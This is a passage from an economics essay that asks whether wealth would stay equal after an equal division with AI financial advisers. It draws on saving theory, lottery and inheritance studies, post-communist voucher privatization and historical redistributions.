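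If everyone followed the same overcautious advice exactly, they would all be poorer than they could have been, but they would stay equal. People who ignored the advice and took more risk would probably end up richer. Following advice badly usually makes people poorer, but a shared error like this one can reverse that effect.

A sudden shared error is more dangerous. Roberts suggests that trading agents might confer and rush into or out of the same asset. Suppose an adviser told all its clients to sell the same stock on the same morning. The first orders might be filled at $100 a share and the last at $70, so people with identical holdings and advice would receive different amounts depending on when their orders were filled. An adviser that traded for its clients could avoid this by combining their orders and giving everyone the average price. If it could only make recommendations, each client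 would have to sell separately, and the fastest would get the best price.

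## Saving, earnings and family

Even if an adviser got everyone the same return, their wealth could still become unequal. Suppose two people each have $100,000 and earn 5% a year. One reinvests the whole return and the other spends two-fifths of it, so their wealth grows by 5% and 3% a year respectively. After 40 years the saver has about $704,000 and the spender about $326,000. If half the population behaved in each way, the Gini coefficient for wealth would be 0.18.

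The second premise of the argument for lasting equality, that fortunes separate only because returns differ, is therefore false. The spender did get something for the roughly $151,000 they spent over the 40 years. If they had invested that money at 5% instead, it would have grown to exactly the $378,000 that now separates them from the saver.

### The most patient household

In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that lasting differences in patience would lead to a "division of society into two classes", with the most patient people owning all the capital. Becker (1980) proved the conjecture in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*.

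In the proof, whether a household's wealth grows depends on its discount factor, β, and the return on capital, r. Its wealth grows if β × (1 + r) is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. A household with a discount factor of 0.96 adds to its wealth if the return is above 4.2%, while one with a factor of 0.95 needs a return above 5.3%.

At a return of 6%, both households save. Their savings pay for more machines and buildings, but each addition raises output by less because the number of workers is fixed, so the return falls. Once it drops below 5.3%, the less patient household starts to spend its capital, while the more patient one keeps saving. The return settles at 4.2%, where the more patient household keeps its wealth constant. The other has no capital left and lives on its wages.

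Hayashi (2020) points out that this happens whatever people earn and however the capital was first divided, so an equal division would only delay it.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. Households live forever, or care about their descendants as much as themselves, and their patience never changes. Luck doesn't affect their wages or investments, and they can't borrow against future wages. Each household also takes the market return as given. This is odd if one household ends up owning all the capital, because it could then raise the return by saving less.

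The process is also slow, and few families keep the same level of patience for centuries. If the two households lived on capital alone and had the logarithmic preferences common in economic models, the patient one would take 66 years to become twice as rich as the other and 660 years to become a thousand times as rich.

Population growth can weaken the result too. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study an economy where new people keep arriving with no capital. In some cases the most patient people still end up with all the capital, but in others less patient people keep some. A likely reason is that the newcomers keep capital scarce, so the return stays high enough for less patient people to save.

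### Savers who never have enough

In Becker's model, the falling return on capital eventually stops the patient household from accumulating more. Trammell and Patel argue that this limit would disappear under full automation, when machines can produce everything people value, or a close substitute, without human labour. The return would no longer fall for lack of workers to use the added capital. If some people kept saving more than others, for whatever reason, the gap between their incomes and everyone else's would keep widening, even if the best AI advisers made all the investment decisions.

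Trammell and Patel also expect returns many times higher than 5%, which would magnify the effect of differences in saving. After 40 years at 5%, the saver in the opening example is 2.2 times as rich as the spender, but the same habits would make the saver almost 16 times as rich at 20%.

Heirs who spend freely have often broken up large fortunes. Trammell and Patel think more families will prevent this with trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital quickly. They also think AI agents may be easier to bind to a fixed policy than people are. An AI adviser that followed a dead client's instructions to save could therefore preserve a fortune that an heir would have spent.

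In a 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell added that some people never feel they have enough capital. They may want to explore the universe, spread a religion or fund an unlimited amount of charity. If they act rationally, they will save more than people whose desire for wealth fades as they get richer, and they will eventually own most of the wealth.

The economist Alex Imas, the other guest, objected that people don't usually want wealth for its own sake. Imas said great industrialists accumulated money partly to win admiration, then spent it on things like libraries. Trammell replied that insatiable savers have always existed, but that their children squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Imas had no answer to the suggestion that a few exceptions could be enough to make wealth unequal.

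After an equal start, though, a few insatiable savers would need a long time to accumulate a large share of wealth. Suppose one person in a million reinvests their entire return and everyone else spends two-fifths of theirs. The insatiable savers would own half of all wealth after about 720 years at a 5% return, or about 200 years at 20%. Trammell's prediction therefore depends on very long lives, long-lasting trusts or extraordinary returns.

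There is some evidence that very rich people value wealth itself. Christopher Carroll argued in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* that the richest households save more than they could want to spend themselves or even leave for their heirs to spend. His simplest explanation is that they treat accumulation as an end in itself, or enjoy the power and status that unspent wealth brings.

### Do people with higher incomes save more?

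Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes found in *Do the Rich Save More?* (2000) that Americans with higher lifetime incomes save a larger share of their income. Differences in patience alone could not explain this. The evidence fitted better with uncertainty about income and medical costs, the wish to leave bequests, and influences that keep poor people's saving very low, such as benefits they lose if they have savings.

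Dynan and colleagues had no direct record of lifetime income, so they estimated it from clues such as education and consumption. *Do the Rich Really Save More?* (Llanes, Thompson and Volz, 2025) instead used work histories. It compared the wealth of American households aged 48 to 62 with everything they had earned, counting pensions and Social Security as wealth.

| Households ranked by lifetime earnings | Wealth for each dollar earned | Same, without gains on assets they still hold |
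|---|---|---|
| Lowest 60% | about $0.25 | about $0.20 |
| Ninth tenth | $0.45 | $0.36 |
| Top 2% | $1.01 | $0.71 |

The top 2% had about four times as much wealth per dollar earned as the bottom 60%. Rising asset prices explain less than half of the difference.

Other research by Fagereng and colleagues in Norway seems to disagree, finding that rich households save a larger share of their income only because the assets they already hold rise in price. Llanes and colleagues reply that the Norwegian study ranks people by wealth, so its richest households include retired people who have stopped saving and young people who have just inherited. The Norwegian researchers also compared households of similar age, and between 30 and 59 the wealthier ones did save a larger share of their income. Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich* describes a similar pattern in the United States, where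 top earners save 10 to 20 percentage points more of their income than the bottom 90% of people born at about the same time.

On the day wealth is divided equally, some people will already earn far more than others. If these high earners save a larger share of their pay, they will start to become wealthier than others with their first pay cheque.

Evidence from Norway suggests that saving can greatly increase the wealth of people who start without a fortune. Hubmer and colleagues studied "New Money" households, which rose from slightly negative wealth to the richest 0.1% of their age group. They attribute 50% of the wealth gap between these households and middle-wealth households to higher saving rates, 38% to higher returns and 13% to higher labour income. Inheritance slightly reduced the gap.

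On these figures, equal returns would directly remove less than two-fifths of the gap. Saving here includes a rise in the value of a company if the owner keeps the shares, because Hubmer and colleagues count that rise as income. The founder of a fast-growing company can therefore have a very high saving rate while living in luxury.

### Uncertain earnings

People with the same patience and prospects can end up with different wealth because their wages depend partly on luck. Suppose one of two identical 30-year-old workers loses their job and spends $30,000 of savings before finding another. At a 5% annual return, that person will be about $165,000 poorer at 65 if nothing else differs.

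Economists study this kind of luck with models named after Truman Bewley and Rao Aiyagari. In a basic version, everyone has the same preferences and the same chances of high or low earnings, but nobody can fully insure against a bad year. People therefore save when earnings are high and draw on their savings when earnings are low. At any time, some people have had a long run of good years and others have used up their savings.

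These models produce inequality, but far less than real countries have. *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity* (Stachurski and Toda, 2018) reports that Aiyagari's 1994 model had a wealth Gini coefficient of 0.32, compared with 0.8 in the data.

The largest fortunes are the main thing missing. Economists describe the top of a distribution by its Pareto exponent, α. When a high wealth or income threshold is raised tenfold, the number of people above it falls by a factor of about 10^α, so a lower exponent means that the richest have a larger share. Stachurski and Toda put the exponent at about 1.5 for wealth and between 2 and 3 for income. About 1 in 32 of the people above a high wealth threshold therefore have at least ten times that amount, compared with between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 for income.

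Stachurski and Toda prove that no model of this kind can make wealth more top-heavy than income if people live forever, have constant discount factors and save without risk. The return in such an economy must be low enough that β × (1 + r) is below 1, because otherwise people's consumption would grow without limit. At that return, people with large fortunes spend more than their interest, so

next year's wealth ≤ ρ × this year's wealth + earnings

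where ρ is a number below 1. If ρ is 0.97, a fortune loses at least 3% a year before its owner adds any earnings. If nobody earns more than $1 million a year, no fortune can stay above about $33 million, because 3% of that is already $1 million.

An adviser that put everyone into the same index fund would remove individual risk from returns, which would bring the real economy closer to these models. The largest fortunes would probably become rarer, but uncertain wages would still make wealth unequal. Aiyagari's figure of 0.32 is only a rough guide to the level of inequality, because it depends on how much wages vary. It also leaves out permanent differences in earnings, such as those between a surgeon and a man too ill to work.

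Dropping any one of Stachurski and Toda's three assumptions can bring very large fortunes back. A model can also produce them by giving everyone a small chance of enormous pay for a while. Hubmer and colleagues tested such a model and found that it matched the overall concentration of wealth but overstated the role of labour income, which accounted for 57% of the gap between the richest 0.1% and the median, compared with about 5% in the Norwegian data.

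### Illness, divorce, children and bequests

Illness can stop a person's wages while adding medical bills. Divorce leaves a couple paying for two homes out of the income that used to pay for one. An adviser can recommend health and disability insurance but can't prevent most of these losses.

The number of children matters because the state divides wealth only once, so people born later start with whatever their parents give them. If two equally rich couples each left $1 million, an only child would inherit all of it, while four siblings would inherit $250,000 each. If every couple left $1 million, and half of them had one child and half had four, the Gini coefficient of the children's inheritances would be 0.30, although their parents were equally rich.

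Trammell and Patel report that about half of the money people leave to their heirs is accidental, left over because they died sooner than they had planned for. An adviser could reduce this source of inequality by recommending an annuity, which turns savings into an income for life. But people who want to leave money to their children would have good reason to refuse.

Gifts and bequests can provide a large head start. In the Norwegian data, about a quarter of the households in the richest 0.1% at ages 50 to 54 were "Old Money". In their early twenties, these households' wealth had averaged about 26 times the national average, or roughly $11 million at 2019 values. Hubmer and colleagues calculate that their total earnings by age 24 came to less than 5% of that wealth. Nearly all the rest must have come from their families.

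### Should an adviser make everyone save the same?

An adviser that respects its clients' wishes will give them different advice about saving. One client may want to retire at 50, and another may prefer to travel while young and work until 70. Both plans can be sensible, but the clients' wealth will diverge. Pressing the same saving rate on both would override at least one client's wishes.

The conflict disappears for people who want to save more but never get round to it. Automatic transfers on payday would help them save, and could narrow the gap between them and more disciplined savers. Current chatbots already tend to advise patience. But for someone who would lose state benefits by building up savings, honest advice may be to save very little.

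Equal saving rates would not produce equal wealth either. If a surgeon earning $300,000 and a cleaner earning $40,000 both save 20%, the surgeon adds $60,000 a year and the cleaner $8,000. The surgeon would have to save less than 3% to match the cleaner, who could not save $60,000 on a $40,000 income. An adviser trying to keep wealth equal would therefore have to tell its best-paid clients to spend almost everything they earn, and few of them would have any reason to follow that advice.

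It would take a law to force determined savers to spend more. Trammell and Patel suggest a minimum spending rate to stop these savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. If the state confiscated whatever people failed to spend of the required amount, it would in effect tax saving above a limit at 100%. They also consider a maximum spending rate, which would stop people from using up assets that they and their heirs will need. American charitable foundations already have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. But at a return of 20%, the wealth of someone who spent 5% of it each year would still grow by 15%, so a minimum that restrained savers today might do little under full automation.

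## What people did with lottery prizes and inheritances

If people save, earn and invest differently, their wealth should diverge even after an equal start. Comparing rich and poor people is a bad way to test this, because whatever made the rich people rich, such as patience or a well-paid job, also affects what they do next. A lottery avoids this problem because winners and losers differ only by chance. If winners are still richer years later, the prize is probably the reason; otherwise, they have spent or lost it.

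### The Cherokee Land Lottery

In 1832 Georgia held a lottery for land it was taking from the Cherokee. The Cherokee fought their eviction in court but had to leave in 1838 on the forced march known as the Trail of Tears.

Any white man aged 18 or over who had lived in Georgia for three years got one draw, and a man with a wife or young children got two. Black people, enslaved or free, and Native Americans could not take part. Officials put about 85,000 name slips into one drum. They filled another with 18,309 slips, each describing a 160-acre parcel, and enough blank slips to make the numbers equal. Then they drew from both drums at once. Bleakley and Ferrie calculate in *Shocking Behavior* (2010) that 98% of eligible men registered, so the lottery did not attract only gamblers.

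A winner paid $18 to register his claim and could sell it immediately, without seeing the land. The average parcel was worth between $464 and $716 in 1850 dollars. That value was close to the median wealth at the time, and the higher figure was almost five years' pay for an unskilled labourer.

In *Up from Poverty?*, Bleakley and Ferrie (2012) identified over 14,000 men in the 1850 census who had been eligible for the lottery and matched their names to the list of winners. They measured wealth as land plus enslaved people, the two kinds of property the census recorded. Eighteen years after the lottery, winners were on average about $750, or 14%, richer than losers.

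On average the prize lasted, but the gain was very uneven. At the 25th percentile of wealth, winners were no richer than losers. At the median they were about $200 richer, and at the 75th percentile over $500 richer. If every winner had kept $500, the difference would have been $500 at all three points. Adding the same sum to everyone's wealth should also lower the Gini coefficient, because the average rises and the gaps stay the same, but the coefficient was higher among winners than among losers.

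Bleakley and Ferrie considered several explanations for why the poorest winners had nothing to show for their prizes:

- **They never claimed the land.** Poor winners were at least as likely to have claimed it as rich ones.
- **They had bad luck.** To wipe out nearly all the poor winners' gains, disasters would have had to strike about 15% of them every year, or about 80% over a decade. Between 1850 and 1860, only about a quarter of very poor men ended up with almost nothing.
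- **They had larger families.** Winners had only about 0.1 more children each, and a child would have had to cost around $5,000 to explain the loss.

Bleakley and Ferrie concluded that people differed in their ability to hold on to wealth. Some may have wanted to spend early, some may have lacked the skill to run a farm, and some may have taken reckless risks. The census data can't be used to distinguish these causes. They also don't show who would have been poor without a prize, so some poor men may have become rich through their prizes while other winners became poor.

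An adviser could have told an inexperienced farmer to rent out his land and warned a gambler about the odds. It might also have advised winners not to sell while the Cherokee case was still in court, since the uncertainty probably lowered the price of the land. But it would have had little effect on a man who understood all this and preferred to spend the money.

### Children and grandchildren

Rich fathers in Georgia tended to have sons who were better educated and richer than average. If their money was the cause, the lottery should have helped the winners' children too. Bleakley and Ferrie followed the families for almost fifty years and found no sign that it did. Winners were no more likely than losers to send their children to school. Winners' sons were no richer than losers' sons in 1860 or 1870, and in 1880 they were no more literate and had no better jobs. Winners' grandchildren were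 no more likely to be literate or in school.

If the winners' sons had divided their fathers' extra wealth, each would have been about $140 richer in 1870. Bleakley and Ferrie could reject a gain of this size under reasonable assumptions about interest. They think the usual link between fathers and sons comes mainly from other things that families pass on, such as abilities and habits. An equal division of wealth would not change those.

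Better information might not have changed the parents' decisions about school. Poorer farmers in Georgia already knew education was valuable, according to accounts from the time.

The results were more encouraging in Oklahoma, where Villarreal (2025), in *Black Gold*, studied the Creek Freedmen. These were people whom members of the Muscogee (Creek) Nation had enslaved, and their descendants. Around 1900 the federal government broke up the nation's communal land and gave 160 acres to every citizen of any age or sex, including the Freedmen. Most had chosen their land by 1901, before anyone knew where the oil was. By 1918 drillers had found oil on the land of 293 of the 6,836 Freedmen. One of them, 11-year-old Sarah Rector, was reportedly receiving $300 a day in 1913.

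Villarreal compared people who had oil on their own or their parents' land with people who did not. Among those who were under 18 in 1910, oil raised literacy by 2.1 percentage points, in a group where 96% could already read and write. It also appeared to raise high-school completion by 6.7 points and college completion by 5.6 points, but neither was statistically significant. Between 1920 and 1940, the odds of having a white-collar job instead of a blue-collar one were more than twice as high for people with oil. They were no more likely than people without oil to own their homes in 1920, but were more likely to own them by 1940.

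The evidence that money keeps teenagers in school is weak, because the high-school and college comparisons each included fewer than 650 people. Villarreal also hasn't yet confirmed how many Freedmen still owned their land when the drillers arrived. Still, it makes sense that money would keep teenagers in school and that school would lead to office jobs, which would eventually pay for houses.

If the difference from Georgia is real, the recipients' ages may help explain it. Half of the Freedmen were 22 or younger in 1910, so the money often came when they were choosing between school and work. They also had little other wealth and faced legal and social barriers to borrowing, so a windfall could pay for things they could not otherwise afford.

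The Freedmen also show how an equal division of land can leave people with unequal wealth. Everyone received the same number of acres, but a few of those acres had oil under them. Bargaining skill made little difference because the government required oil companies to offer nearly identical contracts. An adviser could have helped most by suggesting, before drilling started, that the Freedmen pool their oil rights, if the law had allowed it. Villarreal estimates that the average person with an oil lease earned $257 from it in 1909, when a typical farm family earned about $402. If 293 people had received $257 each and shared it among all 6,836, everyone would have had about $11.

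### Working less after a win

Modern lotteries show in much more detail what winners do in the years after a prize. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues studied about 200,000 Swedish players of working age, who won roughly $650 million in total. People who buy more tickets tend to win more, so the researchers compared only players with the same chances of winning each prize, such as subscribers who held the same number of tickets in the same month.

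Winners earned slightly less from work. Their yearly pre-tax earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize, so a prize of a million kronor (about $140,000) lowered earnings by around 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5% of average earnings. Most of the fall came from shorter hours. Few people stopped working altogether, and winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation.

Lottery winners began working less almost at once, and the effect lasted more than ten years. This suggests that they did not spend the money quickly, because those who ran out would have had to return to their old hours. Cesarini and colleagues also conclude that winners do not squander their prizes. By a simple estimate, the average winner's total after-tax earnings by retirement are lower by about 9% of the prize.

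A large endowment would therefore leave most pay differences in place. It might even widen them slightly in relative terms, because earnings fell by similar amounts for people with different levels of education. If one person earns 200,000 kronor and another earns 600,000, and both give up 11,000, the first loses 5.5% of their pay and the second 1.8%.

An adviser could work out how much money working fewer hours would cost a client in retirement. But it would have no reason to talk most clients out of working less, since buying free time is a reasonable use of a prize.

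### Winners who stay out of the stock market

Swedish lottery winners were surprisingly reluctant to buy shares. *Windfall Gains and Stock Market Participation* (Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues, 2021) reports that a $150,000 prize raised the probability of owning shares by only 12 percentage points among people who had owned none. The prize did not make people who already owned shares more likely to own them afterwards.

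A standard economic model predicted that far more winners would enter the stock market than did, even if entering cost them as much as $31,000. Briggs and colleagues think a major reason winners stayed out was that they were too pessimistic about returns. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that procrastination and buying property explained little, and that the prize's effect seemed to be permanent.

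Advice could make a large difference here, because the obstacle is partly a mistaken belief. The chatbot in Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation steered nearly everyone into shares, though real winners might not follow its advice so faithfully. But the thought experiment has an advantage over a lottery because it gives everyone the same mix of assets, including shares. A pessimist would have to sell to leave the market, and an adviser could argue against selling beforehand.

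Even winners who own shares may become more cautious. In *Financial Windfalls, Portfolio Allocations, and Risk Preferences*, Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues (2023) found that a $100,000 windfall lowered the share of a household's portfolio in risky assets by 5 percentage points. If this caution reflects what people want, an adviser should respect it.

### Debts that came back

Some people use a windfall to get out of debt, but they may not stay out of it. *The Ticket to Easy Street?* (Hankins, Hoekstra and Skiba, 2011) compared people who won $50,000 to $150,000 in the Florida Lottery with people who won small prizes. The large prizes postponed bankruptcy but did not prevent it.

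In a 2008 draft, Hankins and colleagues linked about 35,000 winners of a lottery game called Fantasy 5 to court records. In the first two years after winning, large winners were 1.63 percentage points less likely to go bankrupt than people who had won under $10,000, which halved their risk. In years three to five, they were 1.21 points more likely to go bankrupt. Over the whole five years, the difference was not statistically significant.

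The typical large prize was $65,000. Players who had gone bankrupt in the year before winning owed about $52,000 in unsecured debt, such as credit card balances, so a large prize would usually have been enough to clear it. Yet among winners who later went bankrupt, those who had won large prizes had as much unsecured debt as those who had won small ones, and no more net assets.

Paige Marta Skiba told UPI (2009) that some winners took more risks or bought luxury goods, while others "seemed to simply lack the knowledge to handle large amounts of money wisely". Lack of knowledge is the easiest of these problems for an AI adviser to correct. An adviser with control of the account could pay off the highest-interest debts the day the prize arrived, saving the winner further interest.

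Paying off debts would not keep someone out of debt if they kept overspending. Suppose a person owes $52,000, wins $65,000 and clears the debt, but goes on spending $15,000 a year more than they earn. Even without interest, they would owe $52,000 again after a little over four years. The adviser could prevent this only if they let it limit their spending.

Only about 5.5% of the winners in the Florida study went bankrupt within five years, and most avoided bankruptcy whatever the size of their prize. But bankruptcy records don't show whether the other winners kept their money. Lottery players aren't an unusual group in the United States. Vanderbilt University (2009) cites research from 2005 in which more than half of American adults had played in the past year.

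### Inheritances in Sweden

Far more people receive inheritances than win large lottery prizes. Inheritances are not random, since rich parents tend to have rich children, but the exact year a parent dies is largely due to chance. *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?* (Nekoei and Seim, 2023) uses this to compare Swedes of the same age and education, some of whom had lost a parent several years before the others.

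At first, inheritances reduce relative wealth inequality but increase absolute inequality. Suppose one heir has $10,000 and inherits $20,000, while another has $1 million and inherits $200,000. The richer heir goes from 100 times as wealthy as the other to 40 times, but the gap between them grows from $990,000 to $1.17 million. Another Swedish study, *Inheritance and wealth inequality*, found that inheritances lowered the Gini coefficient by 5–10%, while absolute differences increased.

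Nekoei and Seim found the same pattern at the top. The richest 1% of heirs held 30% of the wealth before inheriting but received only 6% of the inheritances. Before inheriting, the person at the 99th percentile had about 26 times as much wealth as the median heir. This ratio fell to 22, but after seven years it was almost back to 26. Their estimates suggest that, over ten years, inheritances made wealth less equal than it would otherwise have been. This result is less certain because it relies on wealth estimated from people's capital income and property taxes.

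The reversal happened because most heirs used up their inheritances and wealthy heirs did not. The average inheritance was about 58,000 kronor, or $6,700, and half of it was gone after seven years. Nekoei and Seim found that this difference came mainly from the returns heirs earned, rather than from how much they spent. Each year, heirs in all the groups they compared used an extra 13–16% of the inheritance to buy more or work less. The wealthy paid for this out of the returns on what they had inherited, while the others earned lower returns and had to use up the inheritance itself.

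Most of the difference in returns came from what people owned. Wealthy heirs held more of their inheritances in financial assets and property, while other heirs held more in bank accounts. Wealthy heirs also earned higher returns on the same kinds of assets and paid less interest on their debts.

The evidence from inheritances suggests an adviser could help more than the Georgia lottery does, because an adviser can move money out of a bank account much more easily than it can make someone patient. If all heirs had earned the same return and withdrawn the same fraction, their inheritances would have grown or shrunk by the same proportion. But the wealthy heirs' portfolios were probably also riskier, and some of the other heirs might have refused to copy them.

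But equal returns would not have preserved the inheritances. The table shows how much would be left if an heir withdrew 13% of the original sum at the end of each year.

| Yearly return | Share of the inheritance left after seven years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 18% |
| 5% | 35% |
| 8% | 55% |
| 13% | 100% |

Even at 8%, the long-run average for American shares, almost half would be gone. Wealthy Swedes could withdraw so much without running down their inheritances because the years after 2000 were unusually good for the assets they owned. The average heir would have doubled their inheritance in seven years by investing it in the same proportions as their other wealth and withdrawing nothing. In a normal period, an adviser would have to persuade both rich and poor heirs to withdraw less.

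Some heirs had good reasons to spend. The average heir was 48, and a person who has already saved enough for retirement may sensibly use a late inheritance to buy a car or work shorter hours. But even heirs with plenty of money in the bank used up their inheritances quickly, so most were not just paying for things they urgently needed.

### If everyone received a windfall

The average Swedish inheritance was only about 10% of what the heir already owned. Someone who spends $6,700 inherited from a parent may still have a house and savings, and might be far more careful with an endowment that was all they had. The Georgia prizes are closer in size to an equal endowment, but they went to men in a farming economy with few banks and few investments other than land and enslaved people.

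Lotteries and inheritances also differ from an equal division because they only add to people's wealth, while an equal division would take from everyone above the average and give to everyone below it. We can learn from winners how people who gain wealth might behave, but we learn little about people who lose it. They might work longer or save more to rebuild their wealth, and may have more of the skills and connections needed to do it.

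Another difference is that lottery winners are too few to change prices or wages. A Georgia winner who wanted to spend his prize could sell the land to a neighbour at the going price. If thousands of people received land and tried to sell it in the same month, the price would fall, and anyone willing to wait could buy it cheaply. More wealth would therefore pass from impatient people to patient ones than after a lottery. An adviser could reduce the fall in price by telling clients to spread out their sales, but it couldn't find each of them a buyer at the old price.

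If every Swede received a million kronor and reacted as the lottery winners did, total earnings from work would fall by roughly 5%. Employers would be short of workers and might raise wages, which would lead some people to work longer hours again. Dividing existing wealth equally would have a smaller effect, because it creates no new wealth, and people who lost money might work more while those who gained it worked less.

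None of these winners or heirs had an AI adviser, so every estimate of what one could have changed rests on guesses about why people acted as they did. A better test would give an adviser to a random half of the winners in a large lottery and compare the two halves ten or twenty years later. Any difference in how much of their prizes the two groups still held, and in how equal those amounts were, would measure the effect of the advice, at least in an economy where everyone else's wealth stayed the same.

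## Societies that redistributed land or capital

Revolutions, emancipation and mass privatization change the wealth of millions of people at once, along with prices, laws and political power, whereas a lottery makes a few people richer without changing their society. No society has made everyone's wealth exactly equal, but several have made it more equal across a large population. Later records show how much of that equality lasted.

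### Vouchers for state companies

When communism collapsed in Eastern Europe, governments owned nearly all large companies, and few citizens had the money to buy them. Some governments therefore gave every citizen an equal claim on the companies through vouchers that people could exchange for shares.

In Czechoslovakia, an adult could buy a booklet of 1,000 points for about $34 and bid the points for shares in particular companies. According to *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds*, fewer than a million people had registered by the original deadline. Registrations surged only after the Harvard Fund, and then its competitors, promised to buy people's shares back at a fixed minimum price. Fitzsimmons (2002) reports in *Investment Privatization Funds, Banks and Corporate Governance* that over 80% of Czech adults eventually took part. Few of them could judge what a company was worth, so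 most handed their points to funds that bid on their behalf. In the first wave of privatization, funds collected 72% of all points, and the five largest managed 38%.

These funds did part of an adviser's job by choosing companies and diversifying, as the law required by limiting any one company to 10% of a fund's capital. But small shareholders had little say in the ownership changes that followed. Kočenda's *Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance* followed 645 of the privatized companies from 1996 to 1999. The largest shareholder's average stake rose from 38.9% to 52%, and the combined stake of the five largest rose from 57.4% to 69.2%. Among types of shareholder, other industrial companies gained the most. This is good evidence that control became concentrated, but weaker evidence about personal wealth, because an industrial company can have thousands of owners.

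Russia issued about 144 million vouchers with a face value of about $25 each, according to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*. People had until July 1994 to buy shares in their own employer, bid at a public auction or join a fund. Unlike the Czech points, Russian vouchers could also be exchanged for cash.

In the programme's last month, The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization* reported a poll on what people had done with their vouchers. About 30% had sold them, 12% had given them away, 12% had done nothing and 46% had invested them. If those 46% had all held equal stakes and everyone else none, the Gini coefficient for the stakes would already have been 0.54. Investing did not guarantee a stake either, since some unlicensed funds collapsed and their directors disappeared with the money.

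People got very different amounts for identical vouchers depending on when they sold. The Moscow Times' *The Voucher a Compromise That Worked* gives a price of nearly 50,000 roubles on 25 March 1994 and 20,000 on 1 June. Traders blamed the latest fall on a quarrel between the privatization agency and the Moscow mayor's office. A week later, when the mayor changed his mind, the price rose by almost 16,000 roubles in a day.

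A voucher also bought more for some people than for others. Managers and workers could buy shares in their own companies at closed sales, where prices were much lower than at the public auctions. An oil worker could buy cheaply into an oil company this way, but a pensioner had no employer whose shares they could buy. Because of the closed sales, about 500 Russian funds that collected 23.2% of the vouchers ended up with only 5.7% of the shares, according to *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*.

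*From Communism to Capitalism* (Novokmet, Piketty and colleagues, 2018) describes how small groups in Russia bought large quantities of vouchers at low prices. Some also made very profitable deals with the state through "loans for shares", under which the government borrowed from private banks and pledged its stakes in major companies as security. The richest tenth's share of income rose from under 25% in 1990–91 to over 45% in 1996, while the poorer half's share fell from about 30% to under 10%. Vouchers can't explain all of this, because prices, wages and the state were also in chaos. Novokmet and colleagues also found that top incomes rose much less in other formerly communist countries in Eastern Europe, where privatization was generally more gradual.

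### What an adviser could have told voucher holders

According to a University of Cambridge summary of research on mass privatization, people sold so quickly because few understood the policy and most were desperately poor. An AI adviser could have addressed the lack of understanding by explaining what a voucher was, checking whether a fund had a licence and spreading each client's claim over many companies. Almost nobody with such an adviser would have given a voucher away or let it expire by mistake.

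Advice helps less when people sell because they are poor. A family that needs money for food this week may be right to sell a voucher for half of what it will be worth in two years. A lender could have helped by accepting the voucher as security for a loan. An adviser used by everyone might also have raised the selling price, since buyers find fewer bargains when all the sellers know what their vouchers are worth.

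It isn't clear that advising Russians to keep their vouchers would have been good advice. A Moscow Times article attributed the sales to a lack of faith in vouchers and suggested that profits might start to arrive in about two years. For most households, the profits never amounted to much. Novokmet and colleagues report that Russian households' recorded financial wealth was below 50% of national income in most years from 1990 to 2015, as if privatization had added nothing to it in the long run. By 2015, a small group of Russians held about as much wealth offshore as all households held in recorded financial assets at home. People who sold their vouchers in 1993 because they expected insiders to take the profits may have understood the situation better than those who kept them.

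Good advice about shares is only useful if the law protects small shareholders. A World Bank evaluation concluded that managers came out of central planning best placed to pursue their own interests, and that "faith in the voucher approach was misplaced". Giving everyone secure shares in an index fund would avoid much of this problem, but the thought experiment would then assume an honest state as well as an excellent adviser.

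### The grandchildren of China's old elite

The Chinese Communist Party took land from landlords in the 1950s, and during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 it attacked the educational advantages of elite families. *Cultural Persistence through Revolutions*, an early version of a study by Yang, Alesina and colleagues, describes these campaigns as attempts to stop parents from passing on their position through inheritance and schooling.

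Using archives, censuses and household surveys, Alesina, Seror and colleagues found in *Persistence Despite Revolutions* that China's Communist and Cultural Revolutions made the population economically similar in the short run. But almost half a century later, people whose grandparents had belonged to the pre-revolution elite earned 16% more than people from other families and had over 11% more years of schooling.

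The families no longer had the land, so it can't have been the direct cause. Alesina and colleagues found evidence that the families had passed on knowledge, skills and values, and that networks of relatives had survived. This fits the results of the Georgia land lottery, where winners' children gained nothing detectable from their fathers' prizes.

The 16% gap shows that some families regained an advantage, but it is a poor measure of how unequal China became. If everyone within each group earned the same, a 16% gap would produce a Gini coefficient below 0.04, whatever the size of the old elite. Chinese incomes are much more unequal. Novokmet and colleagues estimate that the richest tenth's share of income rose from 27% in 1978, when market reforms began, to 41% in 2015, while the poorer half's share fell from 27% to 15%. Most of this inequality must be among people whose grandparents had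 similar status.

The timing suggests that equality lasted while the state suppressed private property and differences in pay. Once people could again own businesses and earn more for their skills, incomes became more unequal. A financial adviser might have helped the grandchildren of poor farmers invest their earnings, but it couldn't have given them educated parents or relatives who knew of good jobs.

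### Slaveholders' sons

Before the American Civil War, legal ownership of enslaved people made up about half of the South's wealth. Emancipation ended that ownership, and the government paid Southern slaveholders outside Washington, D.C., nothing for it. Between 1860 and 1870, white Southern households' wealth fell by 38% at the median and 75% at the 90th percentile.

Ager, Boustan and Eriksson used this loss to test whether rich families stay rich because of their money. In their 2019 draft of *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, they compared white households that were equally wealthy in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in enslaved people. They had no direct record of slaveholding for most households, so they estimated its likelihood from surnames. Among families at the 95th percentile of wealth, those with surnames common among local slaveholders were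 about 40 percentage points more likely to have owned slaves. In 1870 these families were 15% poorer than the others. Dividing 15 by 40 implies that slaveholding families lost about 38% of their wealth relative to equally rich neighbours because they had owned slaves.

If sons had depended only on their fathers' money, a gap of at least 5–8% should have remained between the sons of these two groups of families in 1900. Ager and colleagues found no such gap. In the published version of their paper, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) conclude that slaveholders' sons had "almost entirely recovered" by 1900 and that the grandsons had fully caught up by 1940.

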